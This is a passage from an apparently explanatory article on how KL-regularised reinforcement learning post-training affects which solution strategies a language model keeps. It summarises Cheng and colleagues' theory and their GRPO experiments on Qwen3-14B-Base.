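The soft optimum for any β > 0 keeps the share at 80%. A run with a small β can still drift toward method 1 early on, when the reward outweighs the penalty, and may stop before the penalty restores that share. Cheng and colleagues' limit assumes that training converges for each β before the limit is taken.

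With exact gradients and full returns, shaping would not change the numbers in the table, because it acts only as a baseline. It can change the result through noise or an inaccurate critic. If the critic's errors briefly shift the policy toward method 2, the penalty can later pull it back toward the original proportions when β > 0. But when β = 0, all true advantages are zero once every answer is correct, so nothing reverses the shift and it can become permanent.

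A similar difference appears when the reference model already solves a problem every time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that the reference is then the only optimum for any positive β. The same is true if the reference's chance of success is exactly zero, though a language model usually gives correct solutions at least a very small probability. At β = 0.004, a solution with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference would dominate the soft optimum, but training would almost certainly never sample it.

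Cheng and colleagues also analyze how training on some prompts affects others. They assume a fixed library of strategies and unchanging prompt features. In the limit of small β, the model keeps only the strategies for a new prompt that are most supported by training prompts with overlapping features, in their original proportions. If none of those strategies works on the new prompt, the model loses any ability it had to solve it.

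In their experiments, GRPO training on mathematics reduced the average number of distinct strategies that Qwen3-14B-Base used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained model usually solved more problems with one attempt but fewer with 1,024. On BoxNet, a task where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 samples for that question, though 16 samples can easily miss a rare strategy. Removing strategies that give wrong answers would also lower the strategy count, so the drop doesn't show that training collapsed onto the most likely correct ones.
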